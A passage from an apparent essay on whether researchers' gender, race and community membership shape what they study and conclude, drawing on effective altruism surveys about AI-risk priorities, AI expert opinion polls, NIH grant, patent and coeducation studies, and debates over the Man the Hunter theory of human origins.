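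Neither column is about AI risk alone. In 2022, a man could score higher than a woman without caring more about AI, simply because he rated poverty and mental health lower. The differences Elsey and Moss describe fit this reading, since they mention that men rated both neartermist causes lower but not that men rated longtermist causes higher. In 2024, women and non-binary people gave higher ratings to climate change and mental health, and Ballan adds global poverty. The 2024 analysts mention no gender difference on AI risk itself, either in their discussion of the ratings or in their appendix notes.

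That does not prove there was no difference. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, men rated AI risk higher than women on average, before any adjustment for other characteristics. But men and women differ more clearly and consistently in how they rate the competing causes, and this can change which cause comes first. If two people are equally worried about AI and both give it a 4, but one gives poverty a 3 and the other gives it a 5, only the first will rank AI risk on top.

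The effect of country is harder to assess. The 2024 analysts first included residence outside the United States as a predictor, and it seemed to affect ratings of AI risk, climate change, mental health and some other causes. They then fitted a random forest, a more flexible model in which each country could have its own effect. Countries varied a lot, but the United States looked like most of the others, and a few unusual countries, such as India and the Philippines, seemed to have produced the apparent difference. The analysts dropped the predictor because it grouped countries with little in common, which leaves open whether country matters. The 2022 results for American residents rest on the same crude split, so they are also in some doubt.

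### Being a man and being a member

Gender and community membership are both social positions. Worrying about AI cannot change someone's gender or age, but it can easily lead them to join a community. The correlation with engagement, though stronger, is therefore more open to the objection that the priorities came before the engagement.

The 2019 survey gives the most detail about how priorities differ between communities. Members of LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, had 2.5 times the odds of making AI risk a top priority compared with otherwise similar non-members (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 3.4). If 20 per cent of those non-members did so, about 38 per cent of members would. People who had come to effective altruism through 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, had 1.9 times the odds of prioritising AI. When Rethink Charity made respondents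 choose a single broad cause, LessWrong members were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future.

Even so, the models of individual causes, which included demographic characteristics and group memberships, explained only 2 to 11 per cent of the variation in ratings. Two people of the same age and gender who belong to the same groups can still have very different priorities. Some of the unexplained variation must be noise, because a five-point scale is coarse, but social position as these surveys measure it predicts an individual's views poorly.

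The regressions may also understate the effect of demographic position, because position can affect priorities through engagement with the community. Suppose men are more likely than women to feel at home in effective altruism, become engaged and then take up AI risk. Being a man would then have affected their priorities, but comparing only equally engaged men and women would miss this effect. There is some sign that men feel more at home. In 2024, they reported slightly higher satisfaction with the community than other respondents, 7.2 against 6.9 out of 10, and slightly more confidence that they would stay. If women who dislike the movement's focus on AI tend to leave, the women who remain to answer the survey will have priorities closer to the men's.

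### Do worried people join, or do members come to worry?

People who already worry about AI may join the community and become its most active members (selection), or people may join for other reasons and come to worry about AI once they are inside (socialisation). Only socialisation would directly support the weak claim here, because if selection is the whole explanation, people worried about AI before they gained their position in the community.

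A single survey cannot show whether people who rank AI risk first are more likely to become highly engaged, or whether highly engaged people come to rank it first. For example, a community of 200 might have 100 highly engaged members, 60 of whom rank AI risk first, and 100 other members, 30 of whom do. Two different histories could produce these results. In the first, 90 people ranked AI risk first when they joined, and nobody has changed their mind since. Sixty of those 90 became highly engaged, compared with 40 of the other 110. In the second, only 60 people ranked AI risk first when they joined, and half of them became highly engaged, the same share as everyone else. Thirty other highly engaged members later changed their minds and ranked it first.

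Average concern about AI can also rise because members who care more about poverty leave, even if nobody joins because of AI or is persuaded to worry about it more. Respondents who rated AI risk highly in 2024 were more satisfied with the community, which fits this possibility, but they did not expect to stay much longer than others.

One commenter on Elsey and Moss's report also objected to how engagement is measured, saying that people count as engaged mainly if they work directly on the movement's causes, so a committed donor to global health may appear unengaged. That would produce a link between engagement and concern about AI risk even if engagement had persuaded no one. Moss replied that other measures show the same pattern, including whether someone has taken the Giving What We Can pledge to donate a share of their income. This is a good answer, since a pledge to give money away would,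 if anything, seem to favour global health, but it does not settle whether people's engagement or their concern about AI risk came first.

Other commenters pointed to jobs and money. 80,000 Hours has pushed careers in AI safety, and by one account Open Philanthropy alone supplied 72 per cent of the money for building the movement, most of which went to longtermist work. Moss doubted that influence simply follows funding, and suspected that the support of prominent members matters separately. If either explanation is right, members may have been socialised by noticing which projects are hiring, funded or admired, rather than by hearing a good argument.

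Still, engaged members have presumably heard more of the movement's arguments than anyone else, so their answers provide a crude sharing test. In the 2020 survey, highly engaged men and highly engaged respondents of other genders gave similar ratings to longtermist causes. Respondents who were not men rated neartermist causes higher than men did at every level of engagement. Shared arguments may have closed the gap on longtermist causes but not the gap on neartermist ones, or the people who disagreed about AI may have left the movement.

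The remaining difference could be one of values. In 2022, men were more likely to agree that effects on the very long-term future matter most, and to accept a higher chance of achieving nothing for a small chance of achieving a great deal. People who held these views also tended to prioritise AI risk. The surveys therefore don't support the warrant version, which requires a disagreement that differences in values don't explain.

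### Following the same people over time

A panel study questions the same people repeatedly, so it can show who changed their mind. Hurford and Barnett (2017) built a small one by matching 184 people who had answered both the 2015 and 2017 EA Surveys. Of these, 36 (19.6 per cent) raised AI to a top or near-top priority and 7 (3.8 per cent) lowered it from that level. If moves in the two directions had been equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in ten thousand tries.

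So selection on arrival cannot explain everything in this group. But the panel had no comparison group outside the movement, and AI was improving quickly, so some of the 36 might have become more worried without ever meeting another effective altruist. The panel also included only people who stayed long enough to answer twice and whose identities the analysts could match.

Hurford and Barnett also found that people who had discovered the movement by 2013 were more likely to prioritise AI than those who came later. This gap could reflect time spent in the community, but it could also have existed when each group joined, because the movement had been attracting different kinds of people in different years. The same kind of comparison on poverty changed direction between surveys, with newcomers less favourable than veterans in 2015 and more favourable in 2017.

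The 2019 survey asked 1,944 people whether their main cause had changed since they joined, and 42 per cent said it had. Most of those who switched had moved away from global poverty, and just over half had moved towards the long-term future. Of everyone who chose the long-term future as their single broad cause, 55 per cent had changed cause since joining, compared with 16 per cent of those who chose global poverty.

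These figures are the best evidence available that both processes are large. They are rough, because they depend on people remembering their old views correctly, and because someone who switched from climate change to AI may have been thinking about the long-term future all along. A supplement to the 2022 survey provides a further hint of selection. In it, 31.5 per cent of respondents thought they would probably have stayed away if the movement had not been significantly engaged with the causes they cared about when they joined, while 57 per cent thought they would probably have joined anyway.

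A better panel would begin before people join. Investigators could survey applicants to introductory courses about AI, along with similar people who never apply, and repeat the survey with all of them every year, including those who leave. Selection would make future members more worried than the others from the start, while socialisation would widen the gap after they join. Where a course has more suitable applicants than places, the organisers could fill the places by lottery. A gap that opened between winners and losers would then be an effect of the course.

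Such a panel could also show at which stage gender makes a difference. Men and women with the same initial views might join at different rates, respond differently to the same course, or leave for different reasons, and each would call for a different remedy. Investigators would need to record the reasons people give for changing their minds, because a five-point scale would not distinguish a member who can explain a new argument from one who has noticed which risks offer more jobs.

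### Optimism among AI experts

Outside effective altruism, the difference between men and women is clearer, but it is harder to connect to the choice of research topics. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 US residents who had written papers for, or spoken at, any of 21 AI conferences. In this group, 63 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. The gap was smaller in the general public, where 22 per cent of men and 12 per cent of women expected this. Expertise therefore does not remove the difference, though the difference may mean something else among experts, who have chosen to work on AI.

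Among women, 36 per cent expected a positive effect, 36 per cent expected an even mixture of good and bad, and 23 per cent expected a negative effect, so most of those who were not optimistic were not pessimistic either. Women were also much more worried than men about data misuse, bias and inaccurate information, but about equally worried about job losses and impersonation, which a general tendency to worry more would not explain.

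The experts also disagreed about whose views shape the technology. When asked how well AI designers take women's experiences and views into account, 64 per cent of the women answered "not too well" or "not at all well", compared with 31 per cent of the men. A standpoint theorist might say that the women had noticed something the men had missed, which would fit the access version. The survey cannot establish this, because it recorded opinions about AI design and did not examine how AI is designed.

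Experts at universities and at companies differed by 8 percentage points on whether AI would have a positive effect, compared with 27 points between men and women. They differed more on whether companies would develop and use AI responsibly, with 60 per cent of university experts having little or no confidence in this, against 39 per cent of those working in business. People choose employers partly because of what they already think, so selection is a problem here too.

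The sample limits these findings. Only 12 per cent of the people Pew identified completed the survey. Half of the respondents were Asian, 5 per cent (roughly 50 people) were Hispanic and 2 per cent (roughly 20) were Black. McClain and colleagues did not analyse the Hispanic or Black experts separately. With 20 people, the margin of error on a percentage can exceed 20 points, so the survey could have missed even a gap as large as the one between men and women.

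Differences in field may explain part of the gender gap. Pew drew its experts from technical and business conferences and from conferences on fairness and ethics. If the women in the sample came disproportionately from the fairness and ethics conferences, as one would expect from Tao and Varshney's estimates for machine learning, part of the gap would be between people who build AI systems and people who study their harms. That could still support the weak claim if gender had affected which field people entered. Pew's published comparison does not separate the effects of gender and field.

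General optimism about AI is also a poor guide to which problems a researcher studies. A researcher may expect AI to cure diseases and make most people richer, but see a 5 per cent chance of disaster and spend a career studying that risk because so much is at stake. Another may expect AI to do more harm than good and work on medical imaging because a grant paid for it. Asking about specific risks comes closer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how a panel of 272 international experts rated 24 risks. But people can rate a risk as severe and not work on it, perhaps because plenty of others already do or because they lack the skills. Pew compared respondents by gender, age and type of employer, so its results do not show whether the optimists and the worriers were working on different problems.

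## How research topics shift when the researchers change: medicine and patents

The weak claim is causal. If researchers' social positions affect what they study, a field that took in different people but otherwise stayed the same would end up studying different topics. Conference counts and surveys of effective altruists could not settle whether this would happen. Medical research and patenting have longer records, and one episode in American universities was close to an experiment.

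Four large studies use such records. In order from weakest to strongest causal evidence, they cover race and gender across American science, grant applications by Black scientists, patents by women, and research at men's universities that began to admit women.

### Race, gender and topic across American science

Kozlowski, Larivière and colleagues (2022), in *Intersectional inequalities in science*, examined 5.4 million articles from 2008 to 2019 with 1.6 million US-based first authors. They estimated gender from first names and race from surnames, using census figures. A statistical model sorted about 426,000 of the articles, in health, the social sciences and the humanities, into 500 topics by their wording. The study counted authors in fractions. If a surname gave an author a 70 per cent chance of being Black, and the article was 80 per cent about one topic, the article added 0.56 of a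 Black author to that topic.

Black authors were overrepresented in research on racial discrimination and sexually transmitted diseases, Latinx authors in research on immigration and political identity, and women in research on gender-based violence, nursing and pregnancy. Kozlowski and colleagues estimated that if the makeup of American scientific authors had matched the 2010 census, they would have published 29 per cent more articles on public health over forty years, 26 per cent more on gender-based violence and 18 per cent more on mental health.

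They call this estimate coarse. It assumes that the missing authors would have chosen topics just as existing authors of the same race and gender do, which is what the weak claim has to establish. But some of the Black women who publish on public health may have become scientists to study it, and a wider intake might include more people who would rather study proteins.

Kozlowski and colleagues also conclude that the link between race and topic applies mainly to minority authors, because white authors are spread more evenly across topics. But a large majority will nearly always look evenly spread on their measure, as they partly acknowledge. If 4% of authors on one topic are Black and 12% on another, the Black share triples, while everyone else's share falls only from 96% to 88%. White researchers' social positions could be affecting their topics too, and this measure would hardly detect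 it.

### What Black scientists ask to study

Grant applications show what scientists wanted to study, or at least what they thought might get funded, before any papers result. *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards* (Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues, 2019) analysed 157,549 applications made between 2011 and 2015 to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. All were for R01 grants, which fund projects that applicants devise themselves. The agency's records included applicants' self-reported race, so the researchers did not have to infer it from names.

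Software grouped the applications into 150 topics. Eight of these contained 37.5 per cent of the applications from Black scientists, and the topics' typical words included "disparity", "socioeconomic" and "adolescent". Eight other topics, with typical words such as "cartilage", "prion" and "corneal", contained no applications from Black scientists. Half of Black scientists' applications involved human subjects, compared with 32 per cent of white scientists'.

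Some topics are nearly a hundred times larger than others, so 5 per cent (eight topics out of 150) is the wrong baseline. Lauer, Doyle and colleagues (2021) provide a better one in *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates*. They reanalysed 96,697 of the applications, leaving out resubmissions and renewals, and found that 15 topics accounted for half of those from Black scientists and a quarter of everyone else's. This comparison still overstates the difference somewhat, because they chose the 15 topics for having the most applications from Black scientists.

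Black applicants won funding less often than white applicants, and among applications that reached full discussion, differences in topic accounted for 21 per cent of the gap. Hoppe and colleagues suspected that reviewers preferred some topics to others, but the reanalysis did not support this. Lauer, who had also worked on the first study, found with the new team that reviewers gave these 15 topics much the same scores as the rest. The difference lay in which of the agency's institutes received the applications. Each institute has its own budget, and the institutes funded between 6 and 15 per cent of the applications they received. At the institute for minority health, about 15 per cent of applications came from Black scientists, the largest share at any institute, and the award rate was one of the lowest. Once Lauer and colleagues adjusted for the institutes' award rates, the 15 topics did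 no worse than others.

The difference in topics is real, but its cause is uncertain. A third of the Black applicants worked at institutions in the bottom fifth for NIH funding, compared with 22 per cent of white applicants. A scientist without an expensive laboratory may study patients' behaviour because it can be done with the facilities available. If race affected where the scientist found a job, this would be one way social position affects topics. If it didn't, the workplace would be a rival explanation, and neither analysis separates these two possibilities.

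### Women's patents and women's health

Linda Griffith, an MIT professor, studies endometriosis, a painful condition that has affected her life. Rembrand Koning uses her example in *Too few women get to invent*, an article in The Conversation, to introduce a 2021 study by Koning, Sampsa Samila and John-Paul Ferguson. They used software from the National Library of Medicine to label 441,504 US biomedical patents from 1976 to 2010 as focused on women's health, men's health or neither.

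Patents by all-female teams were 35 per cent more likely than those by all-male teams to focus on women's health, according to IESE Insight. For teams made up mostly of women, the difference was 18 per cent, according to *Fewer women receiving biomedical patents means fewer inventions to treat women* (2021). Koning and two co-authors estimate that equal numbers of male and female inventors would have produced 6,500 more inventions for women over the period studied, a rise of 12 per cent, or about 15 more in every thousand patents.

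The difference also appeared within narrow areas such as atrial flutter, a heart rhythm disorder that affects both sexes, where women were more likely than men to aim their inventions at women's particular needs. Women may go into gynaecology more often than men and then patent what gynaecologists patent, but that would not explain the difference within these areas.

An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2020), addresses the objection more thoroughly. It follows research areas over time, each pairing one disease with one kind of technology. It controls for anything constant about a pairing and for anything that affected the disease or the technology as a whole in a given year. When women's share of the inventors in an area rose by 10 percentage points, 12 more patents in every thousand focused on women.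 Causation could still run the other way, because a discovery about women's health within a single area could attract women to it.

This increase appeared only on teams led by women. More women in supporting roles made no difference, presumably because someone else had already chosen the project.

### Men's universities that admitted women

The best evidence comes from a change that the researchers did not choose. Between 1960 and 1990, dozens of American men's universities, including Yale and Princeton, opened their undergraduate courses to women. In *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research*, Truffa and Wong (2024) studied 76 of these universities and counted the papers their researchers published with a word such as "female", "woman" or "mother" in the title or abstract. They left out fields such as physics and computer science, where such papers are rare.

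Interest in women's lives was rising everywhere in these decades, so a simple before-and-after comparison would prove little. But the universities switched to coeducation in different years, so Truffa and Wong could compare those that had just switched with those that had not yet switched. A trend that affected both groups equally would cancel out. Administrators chose when each university switched, whereas a true experiment would have set the dates at random. They acted mostly because applications were falling and the best male students had begun to prefer mixed colleges. In 1967 Yale's president told alumni that the question was "what can women do for Yale".

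Women's share of the graduating class rose from 7 to 28 per cent within a few years. Three to six years after the switch, researchers were publishing 44 per cent more gender-related papers. Truffa and Wong reported the same figure when the *American Economic Review* published the study in 2025. Before the switch, an average university in the sample published 128 papers a year in the fields studied, about 4 of them related to gender. Afterwards it published nearly 6 gender-related papers a year, an increase of 14 per thousand papers, from 32 to 46. A separate estimate of the change in the share of papers related to gender was not statistically significant, but it was too imprecise to detect a change smaller than about 16 per thousand.

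Several checks support a causal reading. Gender-related papers were not already increasing faster at universities that were about to switch to coeducation. The effect was concentrated where women's share of graduates rose most. It remained when Truffa and Wong compared these universities with others that had always been mixed or had stayed single-sex, and when they adjusted for how often student newspapers mentioned women's rights. These checks are weaker evidence than random assignment would be, because attitudes at a university could still have affected both its admissions and its research, but the other three studies have no comparable checks.

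A larger share of women on the faculty explains only 6 per cent of the increase, while men writing more about gender explain 65 per cent. Some of these men may have been newcomers, since after the switch more of the universities' researchers had an earlier interest in the subject. But researchers who were there before the switch also changed their topics, and Truffa and Wong attribute at least 46 per cent of the increase to these changes. Gender-related papers by these researchers, most of them men, rose from five to eight a year per hundred researchers. The switch changed the people they taught and worked with but not their own gender. This part of the increase therefore supports the weak claim only if social position includes the people around a researcher, as it does when it covers membership of a community.

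One of these researchers was the Yale psychologist Roy Schafer, whose female students objected to Freud's account of women. Four years after Yale's switch, Schafer published "Problems in Freud's Psychology of Women". Others may have had more practical reasons. In 1966, nearly three quarters of the articles in one leading psychology journal used college students, chiefly men, as subjects. After the switch, the increase in psychology came from experimental papers. Some professors may have begun to study women simply because women were now available to volunteer. In that case, the university's composition would have affected its research without necessarily changing what seemed worth studying.

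The word count also covers more than research about women. Assistants read a sample of the gender-related papers and found that two thirds were on gendered topics, while 29 per cent compared the sexes as part of a study of something else, such as how tobacco smoke and gas cooking affect the lungs. The increase came mainly from papers with the words in the abstract rather than the title, which suggests that many of them were studies of something else that compared the sexes.

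It is puzzling that undergraduates could change what professors studied when women in supporting roles could not change what their teams patented. Perhaps professors are freer to follow up a student's question, while a junior inventor joins a project with a budget and a deadline.

Newer work also suggests that the people entrepreneurs spend time with influence the businesses they start. *Social push and the direction of innovation* (Einiö, Feng and Jaravel, 2025) found in American and Finnish data that innovators tend to make products for people like themselves in gender, class and age. A follow-up, *Social Exposure, Innovator-Consumer Homophily, and Inequality* (Einiö, Feng and Jaravel, 2025), used near-random differences in who studied together in Finland. Entrepreneurs who had been at college with more people from lower-income families were more likely to found firms in industries that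 sell necessities, and their own incomes were no different. The follow-up concerns businesses rather than research programmes, but its design and result are close to Truffa and Wong's.

### How far this carries over to AI risk

Nearly all the topics that shifted in these studies concern one group's body or circumstances. Some AI risks do too, such as filters that wrongly flag African American English, or a medical chatbot whose warnings fail in one language. A wider mix of researchers would probably lead to more work on these risks. An AI system that escaped human control would threaten everybody, so being a woman or Black gives a researcher no obvious extra reason to study it. Community membership may influence who studies such threats more than demographics do. In surveys of effective altruists, engagement predicts priorities better than gender does, which fits this idea, but none of the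 four studies measured anything similar.

Atrial flutter complicates this division because it affects both sexes, yet women and men aimed their inventions at different parts of the problem. A pandemic engineered with AI would also endanger everyone, but a researcher from a country with few hospitals might work on detecting outbreaks early, while one in London might test whether a chatbot refuses dangerous questions in English. Who works in the field could therefore affect which parts of a shared risk are studied, even if the total effort stayed the same.

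The size of the effect can't simply be applied to AI safety research. Silva and Oduro found 2,182 safety papers, of which 8 mention race. If the field changed as much as the men's universities did, the same absolute effect, 14 papers per thousand, would add about 31 papers mentioning race, while the same proportional effect, 44 per cent, would raise the 8 papers to 11 or 12. The university study does not show which calculation is better, and few AI organisations are likely to change as quickly as Yale did.

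Only about 1 per cent of safety papers study people, so a new supply of volunteers would have little effect. Colleagues' questions could matter a good deal, as they seem to have for Schafer. But if safety teams at AI companies work more like patenting teams than like university departments, hiring more varied junior staff may change little until some of them choose the projects.

A study like the university one may become possible for AI. Suppose a company based in London opened a second safety office in Nairobi because salaries were lower there. If the London researchers then began to publish on different risks, and researchers at similar companies did not, that would be much better evidence than another count of which researchers write about which risks.

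### Different topics, the same standards

This evidence concerns only the weak claim, however strong it becomes. The four studies compare what people chose to work on, and none compares the answers that people in different positions reached on the same question. Patent examiners apply the same rules to decide whether an invention is new, useful and not obvious, whoever invented it. NIH reviewers scored Black and white scientists' proposals on the same scale. A drug for endometriosis has to relieve pain in a trial, whether or not its inventor has the disease.

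A study of the strong claim would have to hold the topic fixed, for instance by running the sharing test on men and women who have the same data on heart attacks. Koning and colleagues counted patents for women's health but did not test whether women's inventions worked better than men's for the same condition.

Schafer's case looks like the access version, since the students apparently noticed a weakness in Freud that their teacher had missed, and the teacher could write about it once they had explained it. But this is one anecdote, and the main result is a count of keywords, which cannot show whether a professor learned something from students or merely recruited them. The men's new papers also do not refute the limit version, because a man can publish a paper about women without understanding its subject as well as a woman would.

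Neglecting a topic can still leave a whole profession ignorant of it. Truffa and Wong cite evidence linking the shortage of research on women's health to more frequent misdiagnosis of heart disease in women. A doctor who missed the signs lacked knowledge because too few people had done the studies, and the make-up of the profession may be part of the reason. But a male cardiologist can read those studies as well as anyone once they exist.

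## Theories of human origins and how the choice of rivals affects the verdict

Men's universities studied different topics after they admitted women, but this doesn't show that they reached different answers to the same question. Research on human origins comes closer to showing a change in answers. Anthropologists in the 1960s and 1970s shared the question of how an African ape became a human being, and new answers appeared as more women joined the field.

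### Man the Hunter and Woman the Gatherer

The best-known theory was that hunting by men made us human. Darwin wrote that men had sharpened their minds by defending their families, catching animals and making weapons, and that it was fortunate their daughters inherited some of the results (quoted in Okruhlik's 1994 *Gender and the Biological Sciences*). Sherwood Washburn and C. S. Lancaster gave the idea its main modern form in the 1968 volume *Man the Hunter*. They argued that hunting produced much of what sets humans apart, including tools, cooperation among men and lasting bonds between couples.

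The anthropologist Sally Slocum called this "a theory that leaves out half the human species". Nancy Tanner and Adrienne Zihlman then developed an alternative, which became known as Woman the Gatherer. They drew on the theory of sexual selection, according to TrowelBlazers' *Adrienne Zihlman* (2016). Okruhlik takes her summary of the alternative from Helen Longino and Ruth Doell. Pregnancy and breastfeeding put females under more nutritional stress than males, so females had more to gain from tools for digging up, carrying and preparing food. On this account, they made tools from sticks and reeds long before the stone tools that interested the hunting theorists. Archaeologists could dig for years without settling the dispute, because sticks rot while stones survive.

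Assumptions about the sexes also affected how ethnographers described living people. Wylie (2012), in *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, cites Zihlman's observation that ethnographers recorded small game as gathered when a woman caught it and as hunted when a man did.

*The Meanings and Dividends of Man the Hunter* (Venkataraman, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the 1968 volume already contained much of the evidence against the hunting theory, so the history is more complicated than women correcting men. Richard Lee, one of the volume's two editors, reported that plants gathered by women made up 60 to 80 per cent of the diet by weight among the !Kung of southern Africa. Another contributor described women hunting in Japan and central Africa. A third, according to *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition*, found that Hadza men in Tanzania rarely killed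 large animals. Even Washburn and Lancaster, in their chapter on hunting, counted containers for gathered plants among the most fundamental advances in human evolution.

So men had supplied many of the facts, which were in print by 1968. A theory of human origins in which those facts mattered came later, mostly from women. Many of these women were at the very beginning of their careers, according to *Woman the Gatherer*, a chapter on the anthropologists of the period.

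Wylie writes that within a decade, critics inside the movement had shown that the gathering account was as lopsided as the one it was meant to replace. Few people would now say that either theory was vindicated. Venkataraman and colleagues describe a rough consensus that early humans relied on both plants and animals, divided the work flexibly and depended on cooperation within and between the sexes.

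### Females in the troop

Research on monkeys and apes changed in a similar way. Okruhlik relies here on the historian Donna Haraway, who found that primatologists had long pictured a troop as the property of a large, aggressive male who defended it, decided where it went and had first choice of food and mates. To test whether such males kept the social order, Clarence Carpenter removed the dominant males from a group of rhesus monkeys. He did not remove other members for comparison, so he could not tell whether any disorder that followed came from losing the leaders or from losing several familiar animals. That comparison would have seemed worth making only to someone who thought that females might help to keep order.

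From the 1960s onwards, several women did long field studies of primates. The palaeontologist Louis Leakey recruited Jane Goodall, Dian Fossey and Birutė Galdikas to study apes, and Washburn's student Shirley Strum studied baboons. Field researchers who kept systematic records of females found that they were far from passive. Wylie quotes Susan Sperling's verdict that "langurs with lipstick are no improvement over baboons with briefcases", a criticism of writers who then overcorrected and described female primates as if they were ambitious executives.

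Sometimes the neglected evidence had been available for much longer. The egg puts out tiny projections that clasp the sperm and draw it in, and these were visible in the first photographs of sea urchin fertilisation, published in 1895. Biologists used to describe the sperm as burrowing into a waiting egg, so the projections looked like a minor detail. Okruhlik reports that biologists largely ignored them until the late twentieth century, when some proposed that the egg plays an active part.

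### How a fair test can favour the wrong theory

On the conventional picture, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Science* describes it, social values may affect which hypotheses people think of, but only evidence decides between them. Okruhlik grants the second half of this for the sake of argument. Her point is that it doesn't protect the result:

1. Scientists cannot compare a theory with every possible alternative. They compare it with the rivals that somebody has proposed and developed far enough to test.
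2. Researchers' social positions affect which rivals they propose.
3. A fair test picks out the best of the available rivals, so it cannot pick one that nobody has proposed.
4. Researchers' social positions can therefore affect which theory wins, even if every test is fair.

Larry Laudan had used the first step against sociologists of science, who argued that the evidence always fits endlessly many theories, so social forces must decide between them. Laudan replied that scientists are lucky to have even two credible theories at once, and that they can eventually find good reasons to prefer one. Okruhlik accepts this and asks why scientists had those two theories rather than others. Since Laudan also admits that social factors affect which theories people come up with, he cannot be sure that choosing between those theories removes the social influence.

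The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that anthropologists have two theories about the first tools, that men made them to fight each other and that men made them to hunt, and consider the two equally likely. They then dig up a set of tools. Such finds had a probability of 0.2 if the fighting theory is true and 0.4 if the hunting theory is true. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the hunting theory rises from 50 per cent to 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4), or 67 per cent. Now suppose that somebody had also proposed that women made the first tools to gather food, that all three theories started out equally likely, and that the finds had a probability of 0.8 if the gathering theory is true.

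| Theory | Probability of the finds if the theory is true | Result with two theories | Result with three theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men made tools to fight | 0.2 | 33% | 14% |
| Men made tools to hunt | 0.4 | 67% | 29% |
| Women made tools to gather | 0.8 | not proposed | 57% |

The finds favour hunting over fighting by two to one in both columns of results, so the original comparison was sound. But leaving out the third theory becomes more misleading as more evidence of the same kind is collected. After five independent sets of finds with these probabilities, anthropologists who have only two theories will be 97 per cent confident in hunting, while those who have all three will be 3 per cent confident in it. This is what Okruhlik means when she writes that the best of a set of sexist theories will look better confirmed after each test.

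The size of the effect depends on how plausible the new theory was before the finds. If anthropologists had given the gathering theory only a 5 per cent chance and split the rest evenly, the finds would raise it to 12 per cent, and the hunting theory would still lead at 58 per cent. A new theory can therefore deserve consideration and still be less probable than an existing one.

Okruhlik applies the same reasoning to the background assumptions scientists use to interpret evidence. People who assume that males drove human evolution will count a sharp stone as evidence about males. They could test this assumption, but they rarely notice it until someone proposes a rival theory that doesn't rely on it.

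### Do women hunt?

A recent dispute about living foragers shows how much the choice of rivals matters. In *The Myth of Man the Hunter*, Anderson, Chilczuk and colleagues (2023) looked at 391 foraging societies from around the world and found explicit information about hunting for 63 of them. Women hunted in 50 of those 63. For 41 societies, there was information on whether women set out intending to hunt, and in 36 of them they did. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the evidence contradicts the belief that men exclusively hunt and women exclusively gather.

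*Female foragers sometimes hunt, yet gendered divisions of labor are real* (Venkataraman, Hoffman and colleagues, 2024) re-examines the same sources to see how often women hunted.

| | Anderson and colleagues | Venkataraman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they recorded | Whether women hunted, yes or no | No evidence, never, rarely, sometimes or frequently |
| Women hunt | 50 of 63 societies (79%) | 35 of 63 "sometimes" or "frequently" (56%) |
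| Women hunt large animals | 17 of the 45 societies with information on size | 9 of 63 "sometimes" or "frequently" (14%) |

Venkataraman and colleagues warn that even their lower figures are probably too high for foragers in general, because the sample was skewed. Of the 63 societies, 22 were not in the database that Anderson and colleagues said they had started from, and the original coding recorded women hunting in 18 of those 22. The sample also left out 18 societies for which the database had detailed accounts of hunting, none of which reported women hunting. Some peoples were counted twice under different names. An earlier estimate had put the share of foraging societies in which women hunt at about 7 per cent.

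Anderson, Chilczuk and colleagues (2024), in a *Correction*, added page numbers for their sources and explained that they had counted any killing of land animals or birds as hunting, even where the ethnographer wrote of "acquiring" lizards. That rule is sensible if ethnographers described the same act as hunting for men and gathering for women, but it doesn't answer the complaint about frequency. Among the Hadza, for example, hunting supplied 1.2 per cent of the food that women brought home, and the society still counted as one in which women hunt.

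The 79 per cent figure is strong evidence against the theory that women never hunt. But Venkataraman and colleagues also call that theory "categorically false", and argue instead that women sometimes hunt but men do most of it. Counting the societies where women hunt can hardly distinguish this view from the view that the sexes hunt equally, since we would expect reports of women hunting in many societies on either view. Anderson and colleagues chose a rival theory that was easy to refute, and their result looks much less dramatic when compared with the view most specialists hold.

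Nobody needed a particular social position to see this, because the two teams argued about samples, definitions and page references, which any reader can check. Their dispute concerned recent foragers, and Wylie warns against projecting the roles of men and women in such societies onto deep prehistory.

### Three replies to Okruhlik

A careful scientist can leave some probability for theories that nobody has thought of. If the anthropologists with two theories had reserved a third of their confidence in this way, they would have ended up less than 67 per cent confident in hunting. How much less depends on how probable the finds are under the unknown theories, which nobody can work out. Their confidence in hunting would be 50 per cent if the unknown theories made the finds as likely as the fighting theory does, and 29 per cent if they made them as likely as the gathering theory does. Reserving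 some probability protects against overconfidence, but researchers can't look for evidence of a theory that nobody has specified.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that researchers have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence supported just as well as the ones they accepted. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives, and it would arise even in a field with a perfect mixture of people. Okruhlik argues that some of the gaps follow a pattern, because people who have lived in the same way tend to overlook the same theories. Recruiting different people could fill those gaps, but others would remain.

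A second reply is that new methods may explain the change better than new people do. Lee weighed food and recorded how the !Kung spent their time, and primatologists began watching wild animals for years at a time. New theories of parental investment also appeared in the early 1970s. Women entered the field in the same period, so these cases can't separate the causes as well as the staggered admission of women to men's universities could. *Women were successful big game hunters challenging beliefs about ancient gender roles*, an article from the University of Calgary, credits both further fieldwork and more attention to gender for the theory's fall from favour in the late 1970s.

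This reply has some force, especially for the primates, because nobody could have described what females did all day without patiently watching them. It works less well for human origins. The figures on gathering were in the same book as Washburn and Lancaster's chapter, but nobody built a full theory of human origins on them for several years. Still, Lee had seen the figures' importance and later said that the volume could as well have been titled *Woman the Gatherer*, so perhaps some man would have written the theory by 1980.

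Okruhlik accepts that it was logically possible for men to have done the same work. Her claim is about what tends to happen, and she thinks it is no accident that certain hypotheses appeared as women gained political power and entered the universities.

Her critics can then say that the remedy is more rivals from any source, whether a man who tries hard to imagine how the hunting theory could be wrong, an old book, or a computer program that produces thousands of hypotheses. Logically they are right, because a theory's origin doesn't affect how well it fits the finds. But a rival counts in Okruhlik's first step only when someone has developed it enough to test, which can take years of work and money. As with the suggestion box, somebody still has to choose which ideas to develop.

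### Criticism within a community

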